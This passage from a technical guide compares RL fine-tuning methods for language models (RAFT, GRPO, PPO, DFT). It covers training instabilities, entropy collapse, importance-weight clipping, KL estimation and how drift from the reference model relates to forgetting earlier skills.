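| Problem | Sign in the training curves | Cause and remedy in weighted fine-tuning | Cause and remedy in PPO |
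|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between seeds | Repeated runs end far apart | A few examples carry most of the weight: raise β or add data | Small batches give noisy gradients: use larger ones |
| Exploding loss | The gradient spikes, then the loss becomes NaN | Some weights are huge: cap them | Importance weights stray far from 1, or advantages are too large: clip the first, normalise the second |
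| Collapse of reward | Reward drops, often along with response length | The best response in a group is still a bad one: drop such prompts | The value network is wrong: train it before the policy |
| Loss of variety | Entropy falls steadily, then reward stalls | Nothing lowers the probability of poor responses: add negative examples or stop earlier | The clip holds back rare tokens: raise its upper limit |

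### RAFT, GRPO and PPO on the same task

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these methods. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000. Each round used 1,024 prompts, and RAFT and GRPO drew four responses to each. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward of 1 or −1. The scores are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

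| Method | What it trains on | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct responses, with clipped importance weights | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of responses | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | All responses, weighted by raw reward | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only prompts with both right and wrong responses | 56.4 | 28.5 |
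| GRPO | All responses, weighted by advantage | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | All responses, with a value network | 52.5 | 26.9 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on Qwen, and RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO. Xiong and colleagues don't report repeated seeds, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The gain from RAFT to RAFT++ is more convincing because it appears on both models, although it is only 1.7 points on Llama.

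### Why importance weights need clipping

RAFT takes more than one gradient step on each batch, so from the second step on it trains on responses from a slightly older model. RAFT++ corrects for this with PPO's importance weight and clip. Because it trains only on correct responses, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon)$$

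where $D$ contains the correct responses and $\rho_t$ is each token's importance weight.

Xiong and colleagues also tried the importance weights without the clip, and this did worse than plain RAFT. They suggest that although few ratios stray far from 1, those few produce unbounded updates. The weights also amplify earlier changes, because the gradient for each token is $\rho_t$ times the gradient of its log-probability. The more a token's probability has already risen, the larger its weight in the next step, whereas plain RAFT keeps the weight constant.

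The table below shows the multiplier each method applies to a good token, depending on how far the token's probability has moved from its value under the source model. Ratio masking, which *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used for both PPO and GRPO, ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a wide range, here 0.5 to 5.

| Method | Down 40% | Unchanged | Doubled | Six times as likely |
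|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAFT with unclipped weights | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| RAFT++, PPO and GRPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-LoL sequence, ε = 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ratio masking | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A-LoL's clip is enough to prevent an exploding loss, but it doesn't stop the update as PPO's does.

### How training on successes reduces variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

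$$H = -\sum_j \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The exponential of a model's per-token entropy is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. This reduced the effective number of choices per token from 1.21 to 1.07, and the agent stopped exploring.

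In Xiong and colleagues' runs, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations, when its entropy had levelled off at a low value. GRPO kept improving and overtook it.

A positive weight raises the probability of tokens the model has just sampled, and these are mostly tokens it already favoured. With only four attempts per problem, a rare but valid approach often doesn't appear, so it loses probability to the approaches that do. A negative weight on a common token has the opposite effect, because the lost probability spreads to the alternatives. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this account, finding that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. It also finds that the clipping threshold, the number of off-policy updates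 and the diversity of the training data influence entropy.

Some loss of entropy is the price of learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues that relates performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance can then rise no higher than $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. If the search agent had followed this formula, it would have made about 65% of its possible improvement by the time its entropy fell to 0.070. A model that loses entropy quickly improves fast at first but soon has little left to gain.

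One remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 0.9 to 1 in one batch, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. The limit therefore mostly restricts unlikely tokens. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 for RAFT++ on Llama and left the lower limit at 0.8. Entropy became steadier, and the model did better late in training.

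*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that a higher limit prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. The paper also describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that noise overwhelms the gradient. Logging entropy from the first step takes little compute, and a steady fall or a sudden rise can be an early sign of trouble, before the reward changes.

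### Prompts with only wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues' Reinforce uses PPO's clipped loss with the raw reward in place of the advantage. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, each gets a weight of −1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so all four get an advantage of zero and contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

When Reinforce was tested on the Llama model, removing prompts whose answers were all wrong clearly raised the training reward, while removing prompts whose answers were all correct hardly helped. Removing both, which gives Reinforce-Rej, kept entropy steadier and raised the reward slightly further. Dividing the remaining rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing.

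When the model always gets a prompt wrong, its sampled answers give no information about which is better. The expected gradient is zero because a constant reward multiplies a term that averages to zero over the model's own samples. A single group of four answers still produces a gradient, but that gradient is noise, and it pushes probability away from the sampled answers towards others that may be just as wrong.

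The same argument applies to prompts with only correct answers, so noise alone can't explain why removing them helped so little. They were probably rare. The Llama model's starting accuracy on the benchmarks was 13%. A model with a 13% chance of solving any problem would fail all four attempts on 57% of prompts and pass all four on fewer than one in a thousand. Real problems vary in difficulty, but all-wrong groups must still have been far more common than all-correct ones early in training.

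Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mostly from this implicit filtering, but one of their own results doesn't fit. Subtracting each group's mean from the reward also removes both kinds of prompts, yet this variant didn't improve the reward and drifted further from the starting model. They don't explain why it should differ from Reinforce-Rej. The advice to drop all-wrong prompts seems sound, but the explanation of GRPO's success is less certain.

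*EFRame* (2025) describes a related failure late in GRPO training of a vision-language model on geometry problems. The reward fell sharply while the gradient and entropy spiked. The paper partly attributes this to a growing number of groups whose responses all get the same reward, which leaves fewer responses to learn from and makes the gradient noisier. Adding samples with nonzero advantages can help.

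### Training without importance weights

Clipping is one way to handle stale samples. A\*PO and OAPL, the squared-error methods that fit log-ratios to advantages, leave importance weights out altogether. Sakhi and colleagues explain why this can work by rewriting the squared error. Up to a constant and a change of scale, minimising it is the same as maximising

$$\hat{A}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

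averaged over responses from the older model $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The first term is weighted fine-tuning with weights of either sign, and the second penalises movement away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Neither term multiplies the gradient by a probability ratio, so stale samples can't produce the huge importance weights that make a loss explode.

The target has the same form as APA's, with $\log \rho + \tau\rho = A/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one and $A$ is its advantage. A positive normalising term $\tau$ lowers the target ratio, mainly for responses with large advantages.

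The sign of $\tau$ depends on the baseline. In an ordinary policy gradient, changing the baseline for a prompt affects only the noise. Here it changes the target itself. For the four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, exact fitting at β = 1 gives:

| Baseline | τ | Target for A, B, C, D | Mean reward | Sensitivity of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 (too high) | −0.06 | 0.07, 0.15, 0.29, 0.48 | 2.18 | 6.6 |
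| 1.55 (exact soft value) | 0 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.31, 0.43 | 2.08 | 4.3 |
| 1.00 (mean reward) | 0.30 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.00 (mean reward minus β) | 1.11 | 0.22, 0.28, 0.29, 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.6 |

The last column shows how fast D's ratio changes with an error in its advantage, holding $\tau$ fixed. This rate equals $\rho/(1 + \tau\rho)$, which grows without limit as a negative $\tau$ brings the denominator close to zero. A baseline that is 0.15 too high makes D about ten times as sensitive as under the most cautious baseline.

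Sakhi and colleagues recommend the mean reward minus β and prove that it always gives a $\tau$ of at least 1. The drawback is that each round then changes the model less, as the table shows.

In tests with stale samples, this baseline also kept entropy steady, while under OAPL with a single β, entropy either fell or grew erratically. Caution may not be the only reason. With a single, very small β, OAPL gives correct answers almost no advantage, while the mean minus β gives them a substantial one, so the comparison also tests whether correct answers have any real influence on training.

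### Does the loss need to be complicated?

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format 0.1. Their simplified method, RGRA, keeps GRPO's advantage and KL penalty but drops the importance weight and clip. The figures are average accuracies on five English mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

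| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.7 | 27.7 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Raw reward | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its scores on the five benchmarks average 17.2.)

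RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across all the benchmarks, including tests in Chinese and in science, and tied in one. Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary, which seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues. But they don't say how many gradient steps GRPO took on each batch. If it took only one, clipping never took effect, so removing it could make no difference. Clipping did matter in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, who reused each batch. Until someone repeats the test with several steps per batch, the safer reading is that strictly on-policy training can do without clipping.

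The second conclusion is that negative feedback is necessary. On the smallest model, RAFT and positive-only GRPO collapsed within 20 steps, with reward and response length falling together. The larger models didn't collapse this way, but their rewards stagnated and their responses gradually shortened. RAFT still raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for GRPO.

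The reward may have caused part of the collapse. When all eight answers are wrong, the highest score goes to a wrong answer in the right format, and RAFT trains on it as if it were correct. A weak model produces many such groups and can learn to write short, well-formatted nonsense. Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT removes this problem by discarding incorrect answers. A simple safeguard when running RAFT on a small model is to require the top-ranked answer to also meet a minimum reward.

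Training on the raw reward also went badly, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended less accurate than it started. Because none of these rewards is negative, this was fine-tuning on fresh samples, with each sample weighted by its raw reward. The result is further evidence for subtracting a baseline.

### Is PPO really unstable?

A-LoL's PPO baseline scored below plain supervised training, which might suggest that PPO is too fragile to use. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reproduced this kind of failure and then fixed it. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above. The programming scores are the percentages of problems solved within five attempts:

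| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

Normalising the advantages, which puts each batch on a common scale, recovered 20 of the 26 points on introductory problems. In these tests a correct program received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one received 0, so the advantages were probably much too large before normalisation. Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that larger batches helped most.

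Tuning made little difference on dialogue. Even the first PPO run scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611, on a reward model that wasn't used in training. Baheti and colleagues trained A-LoL on the same family of dialogues, so their PPO baseline was probably poorly configured. Careful tuning doesn't guarantee a gain over the supervised model, though. On APPS with a 7-billion-parameter model, tuned PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems and the supervised model solved 30.0%. Xu and colleagues didn't test RAFT or any other method whose only training signal is positive weights.

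Long reasoning causes a different failure in PPO. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that accuracy and response length both fell as soon as training started, and traced the problem to the value network. Many teams initialise this network from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value then rises as the response gets longer, so early tokens appear to have large advantages. The model learns to favour them and writes shorter responses.

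The usual smoothing of advantages makes the value network hard to correct. With a discount of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end of a response shrinks to 0.6% of its size 100 tokens earlier. Yuan and colleagues made two changes:

1. Before training the policy, they trained the value network on responses from the frozen supervised model. About 100 steps worked best.
2. They removed the discount when training the value network but kept it when computing the policy's advantages.

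On the AIME mathematics competition, with context limited to 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the corrected PPO 41.9%. PPO with only the first change scored 29.4%.

Results conflict on the best discount for the policy, so it is worth testing on each task. Yuan and colleagues got 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.0 (no discount). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, cites one project that found plain PPO notably stable at 1.0 and another in which PPO at 1.0 clearly outperformed GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found training unstable at 1.0, but it trained on only four problems at a time.

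Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence on variation between seeds because they repeated each mathematics run three times. They compared PPO and GRPO with the same loss at batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 responses, using a pretrained value network and normalised advantages for PPO. The best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at batch sizes of 1,024 and above.

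They explain the change by how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the two is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the best alignment possible with unlimited samples and $\nu$ measures the noise. A value network usually lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$. It therefore helps when samples are scarce and can hurt when they are plentiful. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise measure rose from 144 for episodes of 5 steps to 4,032 for episodes of 200. With 128 samples, that takes the gradient from 69% of its best alignment to 18%.

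Agents that work through long tasks in a computer terminal showed a similar pattern, although these runs used only one seed. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 responses, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

Weak PPO baselines therefore explain much of the early evidence against PPO, though more in some papers than in others. They probably explain why PPO did worse than supervised training in the A-LoL experiments, and they may have widened APA's lead, since PPO ran mostly on default settings there. RAFT was compared with a stronger PPO baseline. Even Xiong and colleagues' PPO may have performed below its best, because they list tuning the batch sizes and the policy's learning rate but not the value network. PPO can be stable, but only after a team has set up and checked the value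 network, which RAFT and GRPO don't have.

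## Measuring and limiting drift from the reference model

A model can drift far from the reference model during training even when gradients are steady and reward is rising. Training is meant to change the model, but too much drift can make it lose skills it had before. PPO estimates this drift as part of its KL penalty. Basic weighted fine-tuning doesn't use this estimate, so a team has to measure drift separately.

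### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so in practice it is estimated from samples. The simplest estimate is the one in PPO's penalty, the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the trained model's responses. It is unbiased but noisy. In the example with four responses at $\beta = 1$, the true value is 0.54 nats, but single samples range from −1.55 to 1.45, and about a quarter of them are negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes roughly 100 samples.

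John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, popularised a correction that many RLHF libraries now use. With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the estimate for each sample becomes

$$\log \rho + \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The added part averages to zero, and the total is never negative. In the example, adding it cuts the standard deviation of a single sample from 0.97 to 0.56. But it can also make the estimate worse. If training has lowered one response's probability from 0.4 to 0.0001, that response contributes about 4,000 to the sum on the rare occasions when it is sampled, and the estimate is about 0.4 nats too low whenever it isn't. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the variance of this estimator can be unbounded.

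Their alternative uses the sampled text only as context. At each position it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up the positions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\Big)$$

This estimator is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. Both models already compute the probabilities it needs. Amini and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews, where it gave the steadiest estimates of the methods they compared. Using the matching gradient in RLHF also made training more stable.

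All three estimators need text that the trained model wrote itself. The documentation of one implementation, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that on tokens from any other source Schulman's formula still gives a nonnegative number, but one that estimates neither KL divergence. This is an easy mistake to make with fixed-data training, where the dataset's responses are already at hand. If another model $\mu$ wrote them, the average log-ratio on the dataset is

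$$\text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which measures how much better the trained model has become at predicting the dataset. Sampling settings can cause the same mismatch, because text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 doesn't follow the model's probabilities at 1.0. Dong and colleagues left PPO's generation settings at their defaults partly because the KL estimate seemed to fail with more complicated ones.

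The measured KL also depends on the prompts. A model trained on mathematics may diverge from the reference by several nats on mathematics problems and hardly at all on small talk, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt set. Held-out prompts from the training task are a sensible default. KL accumulates over tokens, so it usually rises when a model starts writing longer answers. It helps to record KL per token as well as per response.

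### Forward and reverse KL

PPO's penalty uses $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse direction, which averages over what the trained model writes. The forward direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over what the reference model would have written. They respond to different changes:

| Change in the model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
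| A habit that had a probability of one in a million now appears in 10% of responses | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| A habit that appeared in 10% of responses falls to one in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |

Reverse KL is therefore better for detecting strange new behaviour, and forward KL for detecting behaviour that has disappeared. Forward KL also takes little compute to track over a run. Its samples come from the frozen reference model, so a team can generate them once and score every checkpoint on them.

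### Perplexity, length and variety

Perplexity on good held-out responses resembles forward KL because it is computed on text that the trained model didn't write. Response length is the simplest check, and it is enough to show that PPO's answers got shorter in the comparison with RAFT on LLaMA-7B.

Variety is harder to measure because text length affects some measures of it. In the same experiment, under PPO with β = 0.1, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.250 to 0.262, while the number of word pairs that occurred exactly once fell from about 110,800 to 102,400. Both changes are what one would expect from shorter text, even though the first suggests more variety and the second less. The measure based on fixed segments of 100 words stayed at 0.597, so it is probably the safest of the three.

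Checking whether the model can still do other things requires running benchmarks unrelated to the training task before and after fine-tuning, because none of these figures measures that.

### How far each procedure can move

The cost of best-of-$K$ selection has a short derivation. Rank all possible responses by reward and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reference model's samples are spread evenly over $u$, while the best of $K$ has density $K u^{K-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density:

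$$\log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/K$ for the best of $K$. Several papers had treated this as the exact KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large $K$ is, the selected output can't differ from the original distribution by more than $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, while the formula keeps growing.

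The formula assumes that the $K$ samples are practically all different. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$. For paragraph-length answers this is negligible, but for multiple-choice answers or single words the true KL can be far lower. They also bound the share of comparisons that the best of $K$ wins against a single sample, as judged by the same reward, at $K/(K+1)$:

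| K | KL at most (nats) | Wins at most | Reward gain, best of K | Reward gain, exponential weights at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% | 2.07 | 2.23 |

The gains are in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed rewards. Going from 8 to 32 samples doubles the possible drift but increases the reward gain by less than half.

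Under the same assumption, one exact round of exponential weighting moves the policy by $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. A budget of 2 nats therefore implies $\beta = \sigma/2$. Reweighting can move the policy only a limited distance in one round, because a move of $d$ nats reduces the effective sample size to a fraction $e^{-2d}$ of the data.

Training in rounds avoids that loss of data but loosens the hold on the original model. Each round of exponential weighting multiplies the latest policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $n$ exact rounds

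$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When each round reweights the latest policy, the effective coefficient after $n$ rounds is $\beta/n$. Zhu and colleagues give this moving target as a reason AWR was unstable in their online experiments. Like APA, weighted fine-tuning can keep the original model in its target, in this case by subtracting a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi_n/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each reward before exponentiating. The penalty cancels the latest policy and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ as the target in every round.

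The rules differ sharply once training repeats:

| Training rule, fitted exactly | After one round | After n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights on the latest policy | Tilted by r/β | Tilted by nr/β |
| Exponential target based on the original model | Tilted by r/β | Tilted by r/β |
| Best of K | At most log K − (K−1)/K nats | At most about n log K − 1 nats |
| All correct answers, weighted equally | log(1/p) nats | log(1/p) nats |

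In the last row, $p$ is the reference model's chance of answering correctly. Keeping only correct answers moves the model 0.69 nats from the reference on a problem with a 50% success rate, and 3.0 nats at 5%. After that, every answer is correct, so further rounds change nothing. With graded rewards, further rounds can keep increasing the drift, and fifteen exact rounds of best-of-8 could in principle move a model 30 nats.

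These limits describe the distribution of the selected or weighted responses. A model fitted to a finite batch can drift less from the reference than that distribution does, as RAFT did, or drift more by memorising examples. A-LoL has no comparable formula, because its clip still lets good responses gain probability without limit.

### The RAFT and APA measurements

A 2020 experiment on summarising Reddit posts compared PPO with best-of-$K$ sampling. At equal average reward, people judged the two about equally good, but PPO's policy was further from the supervised baseline in KL divergence. The KL figure for best-of-$K$ came from the formula above, and the correction by Beirami and colleagues can only lower it, which would widen the gap. However, the experiment selected responses at inference time, and a model trained on selected responses, as in RAFT, may drift further for the same reward.

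Dong and colleagues tested the KL penalty in RAFT, subtracting it from each score before ranking. They chose the reverse direction because it discourages the model from giving much probability to responses that the starting model would almost never write. All four runs used $K = 8$ and a temperature of 1.0:

| KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
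| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 140.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 149.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 142.2 |

Larger coefficients kept the model closer to its starting point but slightly reduced its gain over the starting model, by about 8% at the largest coefficient. Perplexity and length barely changed, whereas PPO's perplexity improved with a stronger penalty. Since the penalty requires an extra pass through both models, Dong and colleagues treat it as optional unless a project has an explicit limit on KL.

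With the same coefficient, the penalty is also weaker in RAFT than in PPO. In the first round, the current model is the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect. In later rounds, it can only affect which of the $K$ samples is selected. If all $K$ have drifted, RAFT still trains on the selected one and raises its probability.

In their evaluation of APA, Zhu and colleagues plotted KL alongside reward. On the helpful-and-harmless data, APA's drift was similar to or lower than that of PPO and AWR for the Pythia models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters. At 6 billion parameters, PPO controlled KL slightly better, but APA reached a higher reward. On the Reddit summaries, APA drifted less than PPO at both model sizes. Training only the last two layers may have limited how far any of the methods could drift in the Pythia runs.

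Zhu and colleagues also varied APA's β on the smallest model, using one seed. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered both the KL and the reward at which training settled, so β does control the trade-off between them. PPO's adaptive controller was less predictable. They attribute the decline in PPO's reward on this model to the policy drifting so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A penalty that takes effect only after the model has drifted can therefore itself cause a collapse.

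### Drift and forgotten skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested in *RL's Razor* how drift affects a model's earlier skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised examples were correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

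At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat, while the supervised models' scores fell, most steeply in mathematics. Supervised training on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and old benchmark scores at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to train on to convergence hundreds of times. A three-layer network learns to label each handwritten digit with a digit of the same parity, so any even digit is a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. Forward KL from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting with $R^2 = 0.96$, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL and at most 0.58 for any measure of change in the weights.

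The fit was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 compared with 0.96 in a toy network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Still, 0.71 is the more relevant figure for language models, and it is high enough to make KL on training prompts a useful early warning, but not a replacement for testing the old skills.

GRPO differs from supervised training both in where its text comes from and in its use of negative gradients. A further test on the chemistry questions separated the two:

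| Method | Source of responses | Negative gradient | Drift and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |

1–0 Reinforce weights correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so it is supervised training on the model's own correct answers. It is the closest of the four methods to RAFT with a right-or-wrong reward, and it behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a contrastive method similar to DPO, behaved like supervised fine-tuning despite its negative gradients. These results contradict a concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues, which credited negative examples for reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. They are compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that negative gradients help a model gain reward, because that finding doesn't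 concern forgetting.

The table doesn't show whether the responses must be fresh or only need to come from the model itself, though, because the fixed data was also written by something other than the model. The theory in *RL's Razor* favours the second explanation. Among all distributions that always succeed, the one with the lowest reverse KL from the reference model is that model's own output with the failures removed. A single filtered batch from the reference model is a sample from that distribution.

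An experiment with the digits supports the same conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the labels that achieve perfect accuracy with the least KL. These are the starting network's own predictions, restricted to correct labels and rescaled. Supervised training on these fixed labels caused even less forgetting than GRPO. Supervised training on the output of a trained reinforcement-learning model also matched that model's trade-off. So the source of the training data seems to matter more than the loss or how fresh the samples are. This still needs a direct test on language models, which would train on a fixed batch of the reference model's own correct answers and add the result as a fifth row in the table.

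### Why probability-weighted training drifts

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) shows how a weighting rule can cause drift without any reward model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the observation that the supervised gradient equals a policy gradient in which each demonstration has a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$. The less likely the model finds a demonstration, the larger its implied reward. DFT cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, treated as a constant:

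$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here sg means that no gradient flows through the bracket. For a token with probability $p$, supervised training applies an upward gradient of $1 - p$ to the token's logit, and DFT applies $p(1-p)$. For a token at 1%, the gradient is 0.99 in supervised training and 0.0099 in DFT. DFT's gradient is largest for tokens near 50% and almost zero for tokens with very low probability under the model.

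This works well when the model already gives the right answer a fair probability. Training on 100,000 mathematics solutions with DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 15.9% to 31.6%, while supervised training reached 18.0%. On a fixed set of the model's own correct answers, Wu and colleagues report 35.4% for DFT, compared with 24.0% for equal weights, 28.7% for PPO and 32.0% for GRPO. After training, more tokens had probabilities near one and more had very low probabilities. The low-probability tokens were largely punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

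The same split drives the feedback loop that Zhu, Su and colleagues (not the APA team) identified in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and neglected tokens have nothing to hold them in place. When they trained on medical questions, where the right answer is often a fact that the model doesn't yet know, DFT moved the model very far from its starting point. Their remedy adds a forward KL penalty:

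$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ASFT}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{DFT}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

with β = 0.05 in the main experiments. The average accuracies of Llama-2-7B on three medical benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Training examples | Supervised | Supervised + KL | DFT | DFT + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
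| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

The anchor's benefit to DFT shrank from 13 points to 2 as the data grew. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, the small gain at 10,000 examples disappeared at 30,000, but the gain was about 4 points at 100,000. The same kind of penalty made ordinary supervised training worse at every size (second column), so staying close to the reference model isn't useful in itself, but it helps when the loss tends to cause runaway drift.

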